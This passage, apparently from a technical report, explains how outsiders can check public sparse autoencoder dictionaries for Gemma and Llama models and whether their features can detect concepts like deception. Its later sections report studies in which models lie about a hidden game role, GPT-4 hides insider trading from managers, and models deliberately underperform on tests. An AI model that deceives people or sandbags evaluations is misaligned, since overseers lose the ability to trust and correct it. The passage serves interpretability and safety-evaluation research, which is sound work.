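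At equal L0, Gemma Scope's transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP outputs, the reverse of what Dunefsky and colleagues had found on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues listed several possible reasons, including a coding error by either team. Because both sets of weights are public, outsiders can investigate the discrepancy.

The paper acknowledges other limits. Researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. Larger dictionaries may use their extra features for frequent combinations of concepts they already cover, and some features fire so often that they are unlikely to mean anything specific. The paper also lists as an open problem whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all. Later benchmarks examined several of these questions.

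### Llama Scope

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the model's 32 layers, they trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, plus a transcoder for the MLP block. Each comes in two sizes, 32,768 and 131,072 features, usually written 32K and 128K. The full set has about 21 million features.

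For training text, He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers, and cut each document to 1,024 tokens. They trained with TopK, keeping 50 features per token, then converted each dictionary to JumpReLU with a threshold that lets 50 features through on average. The conversion had almost no effect on reconstruction.

The dictionaries were trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, so the researchers tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error of a layer-15 dictionary was 12% higher than on the training text, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. This is a mild decline, but the test measured only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't show whether individual features keep their meaning late in a long document.

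To test the dictionaries on a fine-tuned model, He and colleagues applied the base model's residual stream dictionaries to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 chat histories. They saw no significant decline except at the last layer. At layer 15, the larger dictionary raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by only 0.090 on the chat model. They warned that the smaller increase doesn't mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, since predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors. In DeepMind's tests, replacing Gemma's activations with reconstructions sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages, probably because chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users will write. Loss increase is therefore a poor measure of fidelity on that part of a conversation.

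In a smaller check on meaning, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the 20 passages that most activated each of 768 features and rated how consistent they were. The researchers also examined some features themselves and judged about 10% uninterpretable. Neither check covered weak activations, where Aizi had found the Golden Gate Bridge label least reliable.

### A dictionary from outside the developer

Llama Scope came from academics at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, not from Meta, which developed the model. So once a model's weights are public, a reviewer can get a dictionary without the developer's cooperation, and the developer can't choose which features it contains or leave out an embarrassing one. Cost is also less of an obstacle than Gemma Scope suggests. The Llama Scope researchers generated activations during training instead of storing them, and they report that one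 A100, a data-centre GPU, is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size.

Llama Scope's independence from Meta also has drawbacks. The researchers did not have Llama's training text, so they used SlimPajama, which may lack material that shaped the model. Meta has also made no claims about these dictionaries that a reviewer could hold it to. If a feature for deception stays inactive, Meta could reply that an outside group's dictionary missed the concept, and the reviewer would have to show that the feature activates reliably on known examples. A developer's own dictionary would require the same evidence, but the developer would at least have vouched for it. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope can't be used to check each other because they describe different models.

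### Reproducing a score step by step

A convenient example is a 16,384-feature Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. DeepMind's name for the file includes "average_l0_82" because DeepMind measured an average of about 82 active features per token. An outsider can check this and the other scores as follows.

1. Download the base version of Gemma 2 2B and the dictionary, and load both.
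2. Run the model on a body of text and save the residual stream after layer 12 for every token. The count starts at 0, so this is the thirteenth layer. Each activation x has 2,304 numbers. Leave out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of each text.
3. Encode each activation with the JumpReLU encoder, using each feature's published threshold.
4. Count the active features on each token and average over all tokens to get L0.

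5. Decode to get the reconstruction x̂ for each token, and compute the FVU with the average activation over the same tokens as the baseline.
6. Run the model again on the same text, but overwrite the residual stream after layer 12 with x̂ and let the remaining layers continue from there. Subtract the original loss from the new one to get the loss increase.

Encoding has one trap. During training, Lieberum and colleagues divided every activation by a constant C so that the average squared length was 1, and they subtracted the decoder bias before encoding. Before publication they built both steps into the weights:

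b_enc′ = C (b_enc − W_enc b_dec), b_dec′ = C b_dec, θ′ = C θ

The published dictionary therefore takes activations as the model produces them. C is about 149 at this layer, so if a reviewer divided the activations by it again, the fixed biases would largely determine which features fire, regardless of the text.

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives this dictionary's scores from SAEBench, which used a public version of The Pile. The measured L0 was 80.47, within 2% of the number in the file name, which was measured on different text. The model's loss was 2.94 without the dictionary, 3.05 with the reconstruction and 12.44 with the activation removed. The reconstruction therefore raises the loss by 0.11, which means the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about 10% (as a geometric mean). Loss recovered is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or 98.8%.

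This check takes little compute compared with training. DeepMind's test used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Saving layer 12's activations for that many tokens in 32-bit precision takes 18 gibibytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. A reviewer who computes the scores as the model runs doesn't need to save the activations.

### Choices that change the result

Two people can follow these steps carefully and get different numbers, because Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave several choices open or differ on them.

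| Choice | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Test text | Private, similar to Gemma 1's training text | 50 million unused tokens from SlimPajama |
| Length of training texts | Not stated for training; 1,024 tokens in tests | Up to 1,024 tokens |
| Special tokens | Left out of training and scores | Start and end markers left out of training |
| Precision in training | 32-bit | 16-bit (bfloat16) |
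| Versions for each place and size | Several, with different L0 | One, with L0 near 50 |
| Baseline for variance | The average activation | Zero |

A dictionary's score depends on the baseline used to calculate it. Neuronpedia gives Gemma Scope's layer-12 dictionary an explained variance of 0.75, which corresponds to an FVU of 0.25. "Llama Scope" uses a different formula, 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², which doesn't subtract the average activation. Neuronpedia also lists a mean squared error of 1.54 per number and an average activation length of 149. With 2,304 numbers per activation, the squared error is about 3,550 per token, against a squared length of about 22,200, so the same dictionary would score about 0.84 by the Llama Scope formula. Differences between the two suites' published figures therefore partly reflect the different formulas.

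The increase in loss also depends on the text. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on separate parts of The Pile, the loss rose least on a set of mathematics exercises and most on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. An average over mostly English text can therefore hide weak performance in other languages.

Passage length also affects the measured reconstruction error. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, the error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. For the residual stream, it then keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The first ten tokens make up 8% of a 128-token passage but only 1% of a 1,024-token passage, so short passages make a residual stream dictionary look slightly better.

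Special tokens need care because their activations can be far larger than others, and the dictionaries never learned to reconstruct them. DeepMind left them out when averaging its scores. Its paper doesn't specify whether the reconstruction also replaced the start marker's activation, which could affect every later token that attends to it. A reviewer should try both ways and report which one she used. Running the model and the SAEs in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision hardly changed DeepMind's curves.

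The choice of version probably matters most. For layer 2 of the 2B model at 16,384 features, one revision of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository has folders for L0 values of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304, plus a folder called "canonical". A claim about "the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 2" could refer to any of them. A version with more active features usually reconstructs better, so someone could pick the densest one to get a low FVU or a sparser one to get tidy features. Google also changes the repository, and has deleted "canonical" folders from several layers. Outsiders can therefore check a report only if it names the exact folder and repository revision.

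### Testing features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia hosts dashboards for both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so many people don't need the whole procedure. Every feature has a fixed address made up of the model, the dictionary and the feature's number, so a reviewer can cite the exact feature. Each dashboard also has a test field where visitors can enter new text and see the feature's activation on each token. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the field is there because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. The post demonstrates the field by testing a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine on a feature that seems to respond to Star Wars. Visitors can also enter a text and search for the features that respond to it most.

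Live tests are useful because the stored labels can be poor. Feature 12494 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 has three labels, each from a different language model: "specific references to historical figures or events", "Code, database, or technical terms" and "roles and treatment contexts". Neuronpedia shows no score for any of them. A visitor can paste in a paragraph about Napoleon, a database query and a medical note, and see which, if any, activate the feature.

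One label for feature 4096 in the same dictionary is even more clearly wrong. It is "nothing, as it did not activate for any content", yet Neuronpedia gives the feature's density as 0.053%, which would be about 2,500 tokens over the dashboard's 36,864 passages of 128 tokens. The labels from two other models both mention code. Anyone searching for features by their labels would probably never find this one.

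A visitor who runs a live test on Neuronpedia must trust the site to use the right model with the right dictionary, and she can try only a few sentences at a time. Neuronpedia's software is open source, so a reviewer can also run it on her own computer with imported data.

### Rebuilding a dashboard

A reviewer who wants to replace the stored passages can generate the whole page herself with *SAEDashboard*, a free tool from Decode Research (2024) that grew out of an attempt to replicate Anthropic's feature pages. She loads the model and the dictionary, lists the numbers of the features she wants, and supplies tokenized text. The tool runs the model, records the activations and saves the dashboard as a web page. OpenMOSS's *Analyze SAEs* describes the Llama Scope group's own tool for the same purpose.

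The new page should show the same promoted and suppressed tokens for a feature as the old one, up to rounding, if she loads the model with the same settings. These tokens depend only on the weights of the model and the dictionary. For feature 12494, the most promoted tokens should again include "s", "The" and "This", and the most suppressed should be opening quotation marks. If they don't match, she has probably loaded the wrong version or the wrong layer. The example passages and the density will differ, because they depend on the text.

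The main advantage of rebuilding a dashboard is that a reviewer can choose the text. Neuronpedia's dashboards for the Gemma Scope dictionaries above use 128-token passages from The Pile, and those for Llama Scope use passages of the same length from SlimPajama, although He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope dictionaries on documents of up to 1,024 tokens. Passages this short may never properly show a feature that responds to something established 500 tokens earlier. A reviewer can use full conversations or texts in another language. She can also collect passages that ought to activate the feature and count how many fail to, as Anthropic's researchers did in July 2024.

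A single reviewer can also afford to relabel a dictionary. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published open-source code for writing and scoring feature labels. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, labelling a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $14 with Llama or $93 with Claude, though the price for Gemma features may differ.

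### What outsiders still could not check

Gemma Scope's training text remains private. Lieberum and colleagues describe it as coming from the same distribution as the training text for Gemma 1, the previous generation of models. Neuronpedia's settings for these dictionaries list The Pile under "Dataset", which a reader could mistake for the training text. Without the actual text, outsiders can't retrain a dictionary on the same data to see whether the same features appear. They also can't find out why a feature is missing. If a dictionary has no feature for a particular nerve agent, the agent may never have appeared in the text, or the sparsity penalty may have merged it with a broader concept. DeepMind attributes the weak results on Europarl to too little training text in languages other than English. Outsiders can repeat the test, but they can't confirm that explanation without the training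 text.

Llama Scope is better in this respect because SlimPajama is public and He and colleagues released their training code. An outsider could train a comparable dictionary and look for the same features, but still couldn't compare SlimPajama with the text Meta trained the model on.

Outsiders also can't check how the researchers chose which dictionaries to publish. DeepMind stored its activations partly so that it could try many sparsity settings and retrain SAEs at will. Its paper lists the published combinations but gives no rule for choosing among the training runs and no count of those left out. The Llama Scope team trained both ReLU and TopK SAEs and reported scores for both, but released only the TopK ones. None of this suggests that either team hid bad results, and a reviewer can score any published dictionary directly, so selection can't make a bad dictionary pass. But selection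 limits what a good score proves about the method. If a team trains five dictionaries and a deception feature appears in only one, the feature may be due to chance, and a reviewer who sees only that dictionary can't tell.

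## Late 2024 to 2025: what outsiders found when they tested the dictionaries

Once Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were public, researchers tested whether a feature fires wherever its label applies, whether features beat simpler methods at detecting concepts and steering models, and whether a second training run would produce the same features. Many of the results were poor, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's own interpretability team cut back its basic research on SAEs.

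Outsiders used these tests to evaluate the dictionaries rather than the models, so the results don't show whether Gemma or Llama would deceive anyone. They do show a reviewer how far she can trust a feature that a developer cites as evidence. Nearly all of the tests required running the model, so nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could have done the same for the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

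### A feature that misses "short"

In July 2024, Anthropic's researchers noticed that some features stayed off on most passages about their own subjects. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one cause. They studied spelling, where the right answer is clear. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked it for the first letter of another word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe's weights form a direction that can be compared with the features' directions.

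In one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S tokens it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe correctly classifies it as starting with S. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

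Chanin and colleagues then checked whether feature 1085 supplied the missing information. Its direction has only about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity to the "starts with S" probe, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction to the residual stream. Setting feature 1085 to zero affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the fact that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary had stored this fact in the feature for "short". The researchers call this feature absorption.

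The pressure towards sparsity explains why absorption happens. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1. A readable dictionary would turn on both features and rebuild the activation as s + t. A dictionary can get the same result from one feature with direction (s + t)/√2 and activation √2. This lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the sum of the feature activations from 2 to 1.41, with no loss of accuracy. Training therefore favours turning off the general feature whenever the specific one is on. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy example with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only alongside another.

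"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features are completely off and a single other feature clearly takes over. The measure also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then moved the spelling information to a later token.

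Spelling tests don't show how often absorption affects a concept like deception, but a general deception feature might stay off during invoice fraud because a feature for fake invoices has absorbed it. The general feature's dashboard wouldn't show this, so a reviewer would have to collect examples of many kinds of deception and see which features fire on each.

### SAEBench

Absorption became one of the eight evaluations in SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. Most developers had judged new SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. SAEBench compares that score with seven others.

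| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict, from a feature's label, where the feature fires |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features pick out a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often specific features take over from a general one |
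| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact and leave related facts alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge without harming other abilities |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it should identify professions |
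| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one category leaves classifiers for other categories intact |

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000. The clearest result was that Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight evaluations at ordinary sparsity levels on Gemma 2 2B, even though they reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs at the same L0. During training, the first part of a Matryoshka dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the rest, which makes the SAE more likely to keep general features alongside specific ones. The older ReLU design recovered the least loss, but some of its larger and denser dictionaries were the best at isolating a concept in a single feature.

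Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had more accurate labels. But absorption got worse, and for most designs, deleting a fixed number of features removed less of an unwanted cue. Someone who chooses the largest dictionary with the best reconstruction could therefore get a worse detector for a specific concept.

The benchmark's tests of known concepts cover only concepts that have labelled data, which are a small share of what a dictionary contains. Matryoshka's advantage at removing unwanted cues disappeared on the much smaller Pythia 160M, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts poorly. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight results into one score, since the strengths a dictionary needs depend on how it will be used.

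### Detecting known concepts

SAEBench mostly compares dictionaries with each other, but a reviewer who wants to detect a particular concept also needs to know whether a dictionary beats an ordinary probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. Two coauthors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope, so the test was not fully independent.

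The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an address is in Manhattan. For each dataset, they found the features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods trained directly on the model's activations.

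With so many dictionaries to choose from, some SAE probe was bound to win on many datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on each dataset's validation data, then scored it on new examples. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes lowered the average score slightly.

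The researchers had expected SAEs to do better when data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. Ordinary probes generally did better on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts in style or language.

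One of those eight, feature 122774, detects the phrase "living room" much better in English than in French. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English original and not at all on the French. A reviewer who tested the feature only in English could easily miss this failure.

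SAE features helped the researchers find faults in their data. One feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. A panel of three language models later disagreed with 25% of the labels they checked. But an ordinary probe pointed to the same errors.

Better baselines also reduced an apparent advantage of SAE probes. Anthropic's researchers had reported that SAE probes did slightly better when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months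 earlier.

These results show that current dictionaries add little when someone already has labelled examples of a concept. The results are weaker evidence about whether the features are real. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve probes only slightly.

### Steering and AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the main comparison for steering, *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each test from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They then steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards each concept while the models responded to ordinary instructions.

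Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, responding to the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. This penalises the sort of steering that made Claude 3 Sonnet repeat one token endlessly. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. They also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text.

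| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt (steering) or asking a language model to rate the text (detection) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
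| Classifier based on word counts | Not applicable | 0.914 |

The difference between averages is a simple steering vector, which mostly did worse than features in Templeton and colleagues' informal test on Claude 3 Sonnet. Wu and colleagues used 144 texts per concept and found that it outperformed the SAE feature in about 59% of comparisons.

The two SAE rows differ in how the feature was chosen. Choosing it with labelled examples instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the poor detection results were due to labels that pointed to the wrong feature or described it badly. But a simple word count did almost as well, so the detection task was probably easy. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it.

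Later work suggests that the choice of feature matters for steering too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. This partly answers Wu and colleagues, although LoRA had scored well below prompting. Using a supervised procedure also gives up some of an SAE's main attraction, that nobody has to specify concepts in advance.

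Searching by label is an unreliable way for a reviewer to find a feature. If she types "deception" into Neuronpedia and steers with the top result, a weak effect may mean only that she picked the wrong feature.

### The same data with a different random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two runs that differ only in their seed often learn different features. If SAEs find the features a model really uses, both runs should find the same ones. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared in both runs. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M, 42% did.

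These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. Features have no natural order, so feature 500 in one run has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity with the cosine between two directions u and v:

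cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers paired the features once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

A match at a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is very unlikely to be chance, though it doesn't mean that the features are identical. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. In Pythia, the cosines also formed two groups, one of close matches and one of features with no real counterpart. For example, two features for percentage signs had an alignment of 0.75. A feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a best match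 of only 0.10, with a feature for fragments inside longer words.

Many of the unmatched features still had clear meanings. For example, the label for the Supreme Court feature predicted when it fired with a score of 0.865, above the average of 0.72. Each run therefore misses some features that a person would find meaningful. Adding runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

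ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. The 30% figure came from one large TopK dictionary and does not apply to all SAEs.

A developer that reports "the model's deception feature stayed off" has shown only that one feature in this dictionary stayed off, because another training run might have produced a different deception feature, several narrower ones or none. A reviewer should ask whether the feature reappears when the developer retrains the dictionary with a new seed. If it doesn't, the feature may still be useful, but the evidence for it has to come from tests of that feature alone.

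Outsiders can't use the published Gemma Scope files to test how much an SAE's features depend on its random seed. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection, so similarities between the dictionaries may partly reflect their common starting point. Testing this would require training new SAEs with different seeds.

### Evidence that some features recur

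Even a feature that reappears may not be a basic unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that researchers should look for basic units by other means or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

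Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more hopeful account. They assume that every vector a model produces is a sum of a few basic features from a fixed set. A dictionary that is too small for the whole set should then learn the most common features, and a larger one should learn the same features plus some rarer ones. In their main theorem, a dictionary of size m is certain to recover feature i if

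p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where p_i is how often the feature occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. The theorem guarantees much less than 100% recovery. If frequencies fall with rank to the power 1.5, the guaranteed number grows with the cube root of m, so a dictionary eight times as large is sure to recover only twice as many. In simulations the dictionaries did much better than this.

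Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector instead of predicting the next token. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Aizi's tally of Claude's safety features had lacked a comparison like this. When the researchers trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% of the directions matched.

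They also found that a general feature sometimes disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned in an even larger one. This happened to a feature for words starting with "a", but the feature no longer disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once. That suggests an overly strict sparsity setting causes some of the splitting. Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that changing the size or sparsity was unlikely to solve absorption.

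The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Common features may recur reliably while most of the rare ones vary, and Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were the least likely to be shared. This doesn't much help a reviewer interested in deception or bioweapons, which are rare in ordinary text. Peng and colleagues also compared only decoder directions in this test, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match too. Neither of the embedding models is a chat model.

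Matching single directions can also understate how much two dictionaries agree. Suppose a general feature has direction g and activation a, and a specific feature, which fires only when the general one does, has direction h and activation b. Peng and colleagues point out that the same vector can be written in another way:

a·g + b·h = (a + λb)·g + b·(h − λg)

for any λ of at least 0. Both features still fire on exactly the same texts, and the two directions still span the same plane, or subspace. But if g and h are at right angles and have length 1, the cosine between the old and new specific directions is 1/√(1 + λ²), which drops below 0.7 once λ exceeds about 1.02. By the usual threshold the specific feature would then count as missing, although the subspace is perfectly stable. A careful comparison should therefore also check whether features fire on the same texts and whether groups of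 them span the same subspace. This probably doesn't explain most of the mismatches on Pythia and Llama, since Paulo and Belrose found that unmatched features usually differed in meaning from their nearest counterparts.

### The access these tests required

The two SAEBench tests that delete features from classifiers can use stored activations, but the tests of feature 1085 required changing activations in the running model. Paulo and Belrose needed activations for 8 billion tokens to train each new dictionary for Pythia.

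Peng and colleagues studied one model whose weights are not public, Google's gemini-embedding-2. They could do this because an embedding model's output is the vector they wanted to analyse. A closed chat model returns only text, so its users never receive the activations. A reviewer of such a model can't assume that its dictionary shares the strengths or faults of Gemma Scope. The developer has to repeat the tests or let someone else run them.

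### DeepMind cuts back

On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own negative results. They chose to detect users who ask a chat model for help with something harmful, because they wanted a task with obvious practical value. The detector had to work on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also had to ignore harmless requests that contain alarming text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

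A linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version was almost perfect (AUC 0.999), even on the new jailbreaks and datasets. Single SAE features did worse. Combinations of about 20 features fitted the original data well but generalised less well than the probe, the opposite of what the team had expected. Smith and colleagues wondered whether the SAEs did worse because DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts rather than on the model's own conversations. Further training on real chats closed only about half the gap.

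Another test suggested that the dictionaries were losing relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUC hardly changed on the original kinds of data but fell by 0.048 on the new kinds. The missing information was in the reconstruction error, where no feature represents it.

The team did find one good use for features, which was to expose accidental differences in the data. An early version of the task compared harmful instructions with harmless prompts, and one of the best features for telling them apart detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, and the corrections also helped the linear probe.

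Smith and colleagues said the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, and known faults such as absorption and features that fail to fire when they should. The few clear successes seemed narrow or contrived to them. They decided to put less effort into improving SAEs and more into other subjects, such as comparing models before and after training. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless.

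Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed part of this reasoning. He argued that even a flawless dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, so the test was better evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a method justified by its usefulness ought to work on a task as important as detecting harmful intent, and that the size of the gap suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks has a good point about what the experiment can prove, but a reviewer with labelled examples and access to activations should still try a linear probe first.

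Both sides saw more promise in using features to explore a model or a dataset. *Position* (2025) also recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts rather than for acting on known ones. Someone has to name a concept and collect examples before training a probe for it, while a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought to look for, such as the question marks.

Google DeepMind also kept publishing dictionaries. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had given basic SAE research a lower priority, but it released a larger set covering Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and five colleagues explained in the technical paper that many researchers were now using SAEs to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour. All six had also signed the March post.

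## 2025 to early 2026: testing safety claims with public dictionaries

In 2025, researchers began using public dictionaries to test safety claims about models. They asked whether features labelled as deception activate when a model lies, and whether features can expose a model that deliberately does badly on a test. Another group checked whether Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet can be reproduced with open tools. Many findings were negative, which makes them hard to interpret. A deception feature may stay inactive because the model is honest, because the dictionary doesn't capture the concept, or because the feature is mislabelled.

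### Deception features that stayed off

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts a party game to give models a reason to lie. The model receives a transcript of five invented rounds in which it is the hidden leader of the Fascist side. It wins if the other players elect it president, and two of them have just asked which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models tested lied about their side at least once. Anyone can verify these lies by comparing what the model said with its assigned role. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the results don't show that models lie unprompted.

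The researchers then searched the labels of Gemma Scope's 16,384-feature residual stream dictionaries for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the lies. Only feature 5665, for secrecy, activated reliably. The results were similar on selected transcripts in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hides insider trading from its managers. But in these transcripts Gemma was reading another model's lies, which may not activate the same features as telling its own.

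The researchers knew the speeches were lies, so a developer would be wrong to cite the inactive features as evidence of honesty. But the paper gives no firing rates and no matching honest speeches, so it doesn't show whether the dictionary or the labels failed. It also lists feature numbers without the layer, which makes the features hard to look up.

### Separating a bad label from a bad dictionary

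A reviewer who has the model and a set of known lies and honest statements can narrow this down. She trains one linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish the lies from the honest statements, and another on the dictionary's reconstructions of those activations. She also looks for a single feature that separates the two, using the examples rather than the features' labels. She then tests both probes and the feature on held-out examples.

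| What separates lies from honest statements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the probe on activations | The model may not represent the lie at this layer or on these tokens, so the test says little about the dictionary |
| Only the probe on activations | The dictionary has lost the information |
| Both probes, but no single feature | Several features share the information |
| Both probes and one feature with an unrelated label | The label is wrong, and searching by label missed the feature |

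Two other studies suggest that the problem lay more with the labels than with the features. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play a game in which impostors hide among crewmates. Linear probes detected deception with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, and SAE features chosen for their correlation with deception also detected it well. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on Gemma 2 27B's activations with probes on its SAE features. The SAE probes did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets, so the dictionary had kept most of the information. Neither study used the Secret Agenda speeches, so this evidence is indirect.

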